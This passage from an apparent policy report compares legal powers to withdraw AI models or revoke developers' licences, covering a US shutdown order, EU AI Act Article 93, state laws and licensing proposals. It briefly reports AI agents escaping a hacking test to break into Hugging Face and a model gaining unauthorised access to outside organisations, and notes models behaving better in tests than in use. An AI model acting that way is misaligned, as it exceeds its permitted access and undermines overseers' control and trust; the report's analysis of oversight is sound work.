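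The senators' complaint about unclear standards is more convincing. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the government before the launch, but this did not protect it. The company says that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a shutdown would stop nearly all new models. The government had no reported plans to apply the order to models with comparable abilities. Other developers therefore could not tell whether avoiding a similar order depended on their safeguards or on their relations with the government.

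Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The senators also want officials to be able to act quickly in an emergency. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Detailed rules might be out of date by the time the next model appears, but rules about notice, evidence and deadlines would stay current for longer.

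Congress could put a time limit on shutdown orders, as with the SEC's emergency trading halts, which last at most ten business days. This would not require a new regulator like the FINRA-style body proposed after the shutdown. Lutnick's order lasted about ten business days, but it had no end date, so customers and developers could not know how long it would last. With a similar limit, the government could still have stopped Fable 5 on the Friday evening, but it would have had to justify keeping the model offline past the deadline.

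## The EU AI Act: power to withdraw a model without a licence to revoke

The US government had to adapt export controls to switch off Claude Fable 5, but the EU has a law for such cases. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. It has no matching power over the developer, which needs no licence to do business. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent developers questions, but there was no public record of it having a model withdrawn or fining anyone under these rules.

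### Duties without prior approval

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Each such company, or "provider", must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most non-EU providers must also appoint a representative in the EU.

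Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping attackers or escaping human control. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

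Providers notify rather than apply, so they can release a model without waiting for an answer. They can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, but a provider that leaves the code can still sell its models if it meets its duties in another way.

### From a question to a withdrawal

For banks, a national authority usually proposes a withdrawal and the ECB decides, whereas the Commission does both for general-purpose models. It has exclusive power to enforce the rules for these models and must entrust the work to its AI Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*.

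The AI Office usually has to start by gathering information. Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also lets it do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials demand the source code, the model weights and the same access as the provider's own employees. They can also make the provider turn off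 logging so that it can't watch their tests.

These powers matter because the Commission previously depended on goodwill. In May 2026 it had met Anthropic several times about an earlier Mythos model but had not gained access to it, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The Commission may still lack the staff to use the access it can now demand. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

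The power to withdraw a model is in *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products built on models. Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while recall also aims to end its use by those who already have it. The same distinction presumably applies to models. A provider can recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off, but it cannot get back every copy of an open-weight model.

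Unlike Article 18 of the banking directive, Article 93 does not list specific grounds for a withdrawal. It also does not expressly require the Commission to evaluate the model first. But the Commission must act proportionately, so it would struggle to defend a withdrawal without good evidence about the model.

### A request backed by a fine

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider withdraw a model. The ECB can end a bank's licence by its own decision, but a model stays on the market until its provider complies, and the Commission cannot switch off the servers if the provider refuses.

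The provider can be fined for ignoring the request, though. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules on models, giving misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

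It is less clear whether the Commission can add a daily penalty, as the ECB can for a bank that defies it. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but it lists only fines among the Commission's powers and sets no daily rate. The Commission might have to start a new case if a provider paid its fine and kept the model on the market.

The procedural regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on a first look at the evidence. Such an order can keep a model off the market, and the regulation sets no limit on how long it lasts.

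This power may be open to challenge, though no court has ruled on it. The regulation rests on two articles of the Act that let the Commission set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings over fines. Article 93 of the Act only lets the Commission request a withdrawal, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a stronger power than the Act allows. The Commission could answer that proceedings over a dangerous model would be pointless if the harm happened before they ended.

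### What the provider can say and offer

Before the Commission requests any measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, but it can reopen the case if the provider breaks them. These commitments are more formal than the promises Anthropic made to the US government in June, because the Commission has to adopt them in a decision.

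Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Versobank says it had three working days to comment on the loss of its licence. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file, though normally only named outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted documents. This protects other companies' secrets but makes it harder for the provider's own engineers to respond to the evidence. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine.

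The rules on replies and file access apply to fines, not to withdrawals as such. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, gives providers the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety. That regulation requires an authority to state its exact grounds and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases, the authority can act without a hearing but must hold one as soon as possible afterwards.

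The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider could also ask the EU courts to annul a withdrawal, but it would first have to show that a "request" is legally binding, and the threat of a fine is a good argument that it is. The courts would probably review the technical judgement with the same restraint they showed in the bank cases. A developer that won would still be in business, unlike Trasta Komercbanka.

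### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before enforcement began. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation strengthened the Commission's powers over products but did not change its powers over models.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems built on a model that the provider or another company in its group developed, such as a developer's chatbot that runs on its own model. For these systems, officials can inspect business premises in the EU, seal records, and order a withdrawal or recall. They can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company resists.

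The Commission therefore has a clearer way to enforce its orders about a chatbot than its orders about the model behind it. But it can use these powers only to enforce the rules on AI systems, and many of those rules do not apply yet. The same amendments postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until then, the rules the AI Office can enforce are mainly the bans on certain harmful practices and the requirements to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

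The duties on models have applied since August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and its procedural regulation took effect on the 10th of that month.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the letters to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies, with questions on safety, security and copyright.

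Two incidents that summer made the questions more pressing. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

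The Commission then sent both companies requests about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

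Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's agents ran on a research model it had never released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so OpenAI probably has the better argument about that model. The Commission could still ask whether OpenAI's security is good enough for the models it sells in Europe.

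### What a developer could do after a withdrawal

Suppose a US developer sells Model A in Europe, and the Commission has it withdraw the model because the safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak. The developer complies.

After withdrawing Model A, the provider may release Model B in the EU the next day. It has to document Model B, and notify the Commission if the model poses systemic risk, but it does not need permission. It probably could not retrain Model A slightly and rename it, because the Commission's guidelines for providers generally treat later versions from the same initial training run as the same model. If Model B has the same fault, the Commission has to act again, though it could use an interim order. Versobank's owners, by contrast, would have needed a new licence to return to banking, and the supervisor would have looked at their record first.

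The developer can probably keep using Model A in its American offices, for instance to write code or train Model B. It is less clear whether its staff in Europe can do the same. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) exempts some purely internal uses from the rules, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The research exemption covers models that have not yet reached the market, and Model A already has. A request only to stop supplying customers might not cover internal use, so the Commission would have to word it carefully.

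Customers outside the EU can keep using Model A. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers only supply on the EU market. The developer would have to block European customers, which is easier than checking every user's nationality, the step required by the US order against Fable 5. Some Europeans could get around the block by disguising their location. The Act also covers some AI systems run abroad if people use their output in the EU, so a foreign company that uses Model A to serve Europeans could still face questions.

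A withdrawal therefore protects the European market from one model but does not stop the developer from training, raising money or selling elsewhere. European businesses that built products on Model A might lose more than the developer, since Article 93 does not guarantee them time to switch.

### What California and New York can do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

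| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Documentation; notification if the model poses systemic risk | Published report on the model | Published report on the model; developer's disclosure statement on file |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
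| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Express power to take a model off the market | Yes, by request | No | No |

Neither state law gives officials an express power to bar a developer. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a published promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk has some legal force. But the state can only seek a penalty after a breach. The $1 million penalty is small for a company like Anthropic, at about 0.002% of its annualised revenue in May. A penalty of 3% of that revenue would be about $1.4 billion.

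The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. New York put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks and closed Signature Bank in March 2023. The Act does not give the department power to shut down an AI developer.

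### Acting against the model or the company

The danger often comes from a particular model, which is a reason to act against that model rather than the whole company. An authority can test the model, describe the fault and say what would fix it, which is easier than proving that a company is unfit. Customers can usually move to another model from the same developer. A regulator may also be more willing to use a power that doesn't threaten thousands of jobs, which makes the threat more believable than a threat to revoke a large bank's charter.

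This works less well against a company that keeps breaking the rules. Developers now release new models every few months, and an evaluation followed by a case over fines could easily take longer, so the developer may have replaced the model by the time the Commission acts. The Commission could fine the company again or act against each new model, which might eventually push the company out of the European market. But each case would need new evidence, and the developer could keep selling in the meantime unless the Commission obtained an interim order. A bank supervisor can treat years of similar breaches as a reason to end the whole business, as the ECB did with Versobank.

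Some faults, such as poor security, misleading answers to officials or careless internal testing, lie with the company rather than a single product and can affect every model it makes. Withdrawing a public model would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because most of them ran on a model that no customer could buy. Binding commitments could address some of these faults if they covered the developer's testing and security, much as TD Bank's order requires it to repair its controls. They would be weaker than that order, since the Commission has no clear power to cap a developer's growth while the developer fixes the faults.

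## Proposals to license frontier AI developers

No frontier AI developer has a licence, so the European Commission has none to revoke. Proposals to license developers go back at least to May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and "could take that license away", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Later authors have written much more about how a developer would get permission than about how it would lose it.

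### Borrowing revocation from finance

Microsoft's president soon made a similar request. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that called for licensing advanced models.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took the idea of revocation directly from financial law. It cited Article 18 of the banking directive, the corresponding rules for fund managers and the SEC's power over company shares. The SEC's power fits less well, since it leaves the company in business.

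They would bar a company from the market only in extreme cases. Their example is a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, contributes to billions of dollars of damage and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. Similarly, Versobank lost its licence after it committed repeated breaches and did not carry out an order.

A licence could cover the release of a model, its development or both. Anderljung and colleagues see a case for covering development too, because a model could be stolen before its release and developers use models internally before they sell them. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) adds the data centre as a third stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. The Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new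 agency could issue the licences.

The effect of revocation would depend on which stage the licence covers. A developer that lost only its release licence could still train models and use them internally, while one that lost only its development licence could presumably keep selling models it had already released. A regulator would have to revoke both licences to end the developer's frontier business.

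### ControlAI's three licences

The most detailed scheme comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train | A plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that is too dangerous |
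| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second | Tracking of hardware and identity checks on customers |
| Application | Developers who build products on a licensed model | Continued compliance after any changes; automatic approval if they add no significant capabilities |

ControlAI's training threshold of 10^25 operations is the same one at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. At that point a developer in the EU only has to notify the Commission, whereas under ControlAI's proposal it would have to apply for a licence and wait for a decision. The data-centre threshold of 10^17 operations per second is low by comparison. A data centre running at that rate would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach the training threshold. ControlAI may have set the data-centre threshold low so that a developer could not avoid scrutiny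 by spreading its training over several small sites.

The regulator would also enforce four prohibitions, even on models below the thresholds. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI without a robust argument for its safety, AI that can escape its designated environment, or AI that improves or develops other AI. If a developer broke one of these rules, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges against it.

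Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that AI systems are already automating AI research and development, so most or all frontier developers would probably be in breach of the last prohibition on the first day. The regulator would then have grounds to revoke nearly every licence, and ControlAI gives no criteria for choosing which to revoke. OpenAI might also have lost its licences under the rule on escape, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

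Deleting a developer's systems goes further than closing a bank. A liquidator can sell a closed bank's loans, but if a regulator wrongly deleted a developer's model weights, the developer would have to train the model again at great expense. ControlAI mentions no notice, hearing or appeal before deletion, and no time for customers to switch providers. Its scheme is a short outline, though, and a legislature could add these protections.

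The loss of one licence could also harm other firms. Application licences cover products built on a licensed model, so the makers of those products might have to stop offering them if the regulator shut the model down. Revoking a data centre's compute licence would affect every developer that rents computing power there.

ControlAI's American version, also titled *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes the regulator more fully. Commissioners from both parties would run it, as at the SEC, and fees from the companies it regulates could fund it. A board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications. But this version omits the sentence about revoking licences, and Congress would have to add that power because an agency has only the powers a statute gives it. This version also contains a wording error. Read literally, it permits AI only where nobody can make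 a robust case for its safety.

### Amodei's plan to block dangerous models

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the US government to block dangerous models the way it stops unsafe aircraft from taking off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that his proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

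The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because developers would not need official approval before releasing each model. They would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

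A government agency would review the results. It could act if the developer had not completed the required work, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could also act if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. The agency could seek fines or, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already released. It could also seek to stop the developer from releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation.

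That last measure resembles suspending a licence, because it applies to everything the developer wants to release next. TD Bank similarly needs its supervisor's clearance for new branches until it has fixed its controls. Under Anthropic's proposal, fines would rise with repeated violations, but there would be no permanent ban.

Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of these powers. The agency might have to sue to obtain any remedy, and an emergency measure could lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Models with equivalent capabilities would have to meet the same standards. Two days later, Lutnick issued an order against two of Anthropic's models without court approval or an end date.

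One of the safeguards would prevent the agency from relying on its own assessment of risk. If the developer and a qualified evaluator both missed a danger that officials had noticed, the agency could do nothing under this law. It would be safer to let officials act briefly on their own evidence and then require them to defend it in court.

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would not let an evaluator block a release, and it specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July Altman favoured a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to markets and frontier models as leverage. A company that lost its certificate might lose customers abroad, so the certificate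 would work somewhat like the licence he proposed in 2023.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit the most advanced AI altogether. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, announced on 3 September 2026, has not become law. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might cover models already on sale. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

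This act would ban everyone from building superintelligence, whereas a licence allows an activity for those who meet its conditions. It would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. If developers then needed the agency's approval to continue, the pause would in effect lead to licensing.

Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face "the corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary does not define the corporate penalty, though the phrase usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. Dissolution would go much further than revoking an AI licence, which would still let a company like Google run its search engine. Most American companies get their charters from states, so Congress would have to explain how a federal agency could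 end them.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors argue that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop development if it outran their safeguards, but took no meaningful steps to do so. This is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had described a two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). But the pause was short, and OpenAI itself decided when it would end.

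Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill's support in Congress was unclear when its sponsors announced it. Experience in the states is discouraging for the sponsors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS's survey of bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed to gain traction, while more modest ones that followed industry practice had become law.

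### Losing legal protection instead of permission

A developer could also lose a legal protection, which would be less serious than losing its permission to operate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer for compensation unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

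A private body would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw the developer's protection from lawsuits by victims of misuse if it stopped complying. The developer could still train and sell models, so customers would keep the service they relied on and nobody would have to arrange a wind-down. The private body might therefore use this sanction more readily than a supervisor closes a bank.

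How much losing the certificate would hurt a developer depends on what it expects lawsuits to cost. Ball thinks a single bad ruling could set the American AI industry back by many months, which would make protection from lawsuits valuable. Corporate customers in regulated industries might also insist on a certificate. But a developer that expects to win its cases has little to lose, and one that could never afford to pay for a catastrophe may not care much about the size of the claims.

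The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as damage done by a model that escapes from internal tests. OpenAI would have been liable for the damage to Hugging Face with or without a certificate. The private body could still have punished poor security by withdrawing OpenAI's protection against other claims.

The commission could also revoke the private body's licence, for instance if the body had ignored violations. Every developer the body had certified would then lose its protection, including those that had complied. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, and accepts that the measure is blunt. Revocation may be hard to use against a body that certifies most of the industry, for much the same reason that supervisors hesitate to close a large bank.

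SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposes a similar exchange. State-approved private organisations would certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage.

Others doubt that private certification is enough. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let private bodies gradually take over safety checks, but only if the government approved those bodies and kept the authority to act when they failed. Anthropic opposes giving developers immunity merely for following federal rules. The power to stop a model also seems necessary for catastrophic risks, because compensation comes only after the harm.

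### Would licences protect the largest companies?

The Brookings article is by a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In the former chair's experience, those licences kept competitors out and enriched their holders, who then used their political influence to weaken the duties that came with the licences. If AI licences had the same effect, revocation would become less likely over time, because the regulator would face a few powerful companies with few rivals to replace them.

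A high licensing threshold would help by exempting small firms, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers that do need a licence. Neither measure fully removes the advantage that licensing gives large companies. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while a start-up would have to build them. Suspicion is also reasonable when the companies asking for strict rules are the ones best able to meet them.

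This criticism applies more to conditions for entry than to revocation, which threatens companies already in the market. A legislature worried about favouring incumbents could make a licence easy to get but also easy to revoke. The regulator would then rely more on inspections after granting licences and would need enough staff to carry them out.

Competition is not guaranteed to be open without a formal licence either. ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria. A small developer without contacts in Washington would probably find published licence conditions easier to deal with. David Sacks derides Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, but Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

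Brookings also objects that licensing would be impractical. The Federal Communications Commission once shut down an unlicensed radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. "Pirate AI" could be even easier to run, since anyone can download an open-weight model for free and modify it.

Training a frontier model requires large data centres, which a regulator can find. Running or adapting a downloaded model is much easier. Licensing could therefore control who trains the next frontier model, but not who uses models whose weights are already public.

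### Can a regulator approve a product it cannot define?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether AI is suited to the kind of approval the US Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs. The regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. This works best if the regulator can identify the product, measure its risks, watch the tests and detect unapproved sales.

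A drug is a particular molecule, and doctors know a lot about common dangers such as liver damage, whereas a model can change when someone trains it further or connects it to other software, and it may cause harms that nobody has thought to test for. Some models may also behave better in tests than in use. Supervision would also be difficult. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people when enforcement began.

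If a regulator cannot say which harms to expect, it will struggle to prove that a developer should lose its licence. It could avoid this problem by basing revocation on conduct. Several grounds for revoking a bank's licence, such as false statements and poor governance, do not require the supervisor to predict a particular loss. An AI regulator could likewise act against a developer that lied about its tests, refused an inspection or repeatedly failed to secure its models.

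US drug regulation also began without premarket approval. From 1906 the government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it did not review new ones before sale until the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof that they worked until 1962. A legislature could likewise start regulating AI without licensing, as the EU has done, and add licensing once the tests are better. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from lighter rules first, but warn that the worst harms may occur before anyone has learned enough.

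Requiring approval for each new model would give a regulator influence over developers even if it never revoked a licence. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company tries to stay on good terms with the agency that will decide whether to approve its next drug. Frontier developers are in a similar position, and a delayed approval might worry them more than a remote threat of revocation. But an official could abuse this power by delaying a disfavoured company's model without giving a reason, so the law would need to set deadlines for decisions.

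### Licensing companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers rather than individual models, but they do not say whether these companies should need a licence. They mention options ranging from disclosure to the intensive controls on nuclear power plants. They argue that a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. AI services are closer to banking, because attackers keep finding new weaknesses and the developer has to keep responding. Some risks, such as sabotage by an employee or the theft of a secret training method, do not depend on a model's properties.

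A threshold for models is also hard to write. If it is based on the number of training operations, legislators have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing power used to generate training data. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Revocation could have the same effect if a developer lost its licence for finding a danger. A sensible law would instead punish developers for hiding a danger or failing to deal with it.

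Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already has tests for whether companies are under common control. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say that other measures would then be necessary.

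A company licence would let the regulator act on a developer's whole record, which is difficult under the EU's powers over single models. But revocation would end all of the company's frontier work, so the regulator might hesitate to use it against a large developer, as US supervisors hesitated with TD Bank.

Any threshold also limits what revocation can achieve. A bank without a licence may not take any deposits from the public, but a developer without ControlAI's training licence could still train models just below 10^25 operations. Those models could still support a serious business, because more efficient algorithms let the same computing power train a better model over time. Ball estimated in 2025 that AI algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year. ControlAI's prohibitions also apply to these smaller models, but they ban dangerous abilities, not developers that have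 lost their licence.

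## The proposed FINRA-style body for frontier AI

FINRA can end a broker's business without revoking a government licence, because a broker generally has to belong to FINRA to serve the public. In 2026 a law student, Google and the US Treasury Secretary all promoted a similar body for frontier AI developers. It would be a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members, overseen by a government agency. By early December no such body existed. Six companies had instead promised the White House to each hire a safety auditor by the end of the year.

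### From a law student's article to the White House

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published in April, Harvard Law School student Mark Thomas (2026) argues that competition stops developers from being as careful as they would like. A developer that tests its models for longer releases them later and loses customers to its rivals. If every developer had to follow the same rules, caution would no longer put any of them at a disadvantage. Thomas proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI, write those rules. The forum had no legal powers, so Congress would have to grant them.

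Google adopted the idea in June. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), proposed an organisation that would set safety standards and verify "independent, voluntary audits". Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls it a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, and lists FINRA, the American Medical Association (AMA) and the state bar associations among its models. The AMA is a weak model because a doctor can practise without joining it.

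Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would submit their models for testing about 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

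His rivals were unusually supportive of the plan. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026). Even David Sacks, who mocked Anthropic's proposal for a federal agency, preferred this plan to direct government regulation.

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent, FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the report, carried by Claims Journal, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet done so. The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and developers who wanted something more predictable than the Fable 5 order. Bloomberg could not establish which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what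 the SEC would do.

Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An executive order probably could not have created a full equivalent of FINRA, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and give the body's rules the force of law.

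### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September the administration and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It leaves enforcement to the companies and carries no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

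The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents had done that to Hugging Face in July. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

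The accord includes outside inspection, as the FINRA model does, but no compulsory membership and no power to punish. Each company hires its own auditor, and the audits themselves have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that ignored the December deadlines would break a promise but probably not the law. It might still hesitate, because the government has shown that it can use export controls against a developer.

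The accord could be a first step towards a FINRA-style body or a substitute for one. Thomas had suggested starting with a voluntary agreement that exempted developers from antitrust law while they wrote common testing guidelines. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the approved standards, which would have given developers a commercial reason to join even before Congress acted.

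### How Thomas's body would work

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such a body would work. Thomas revised his plan in July, after Hassabis and Bessent had taken up the idea.

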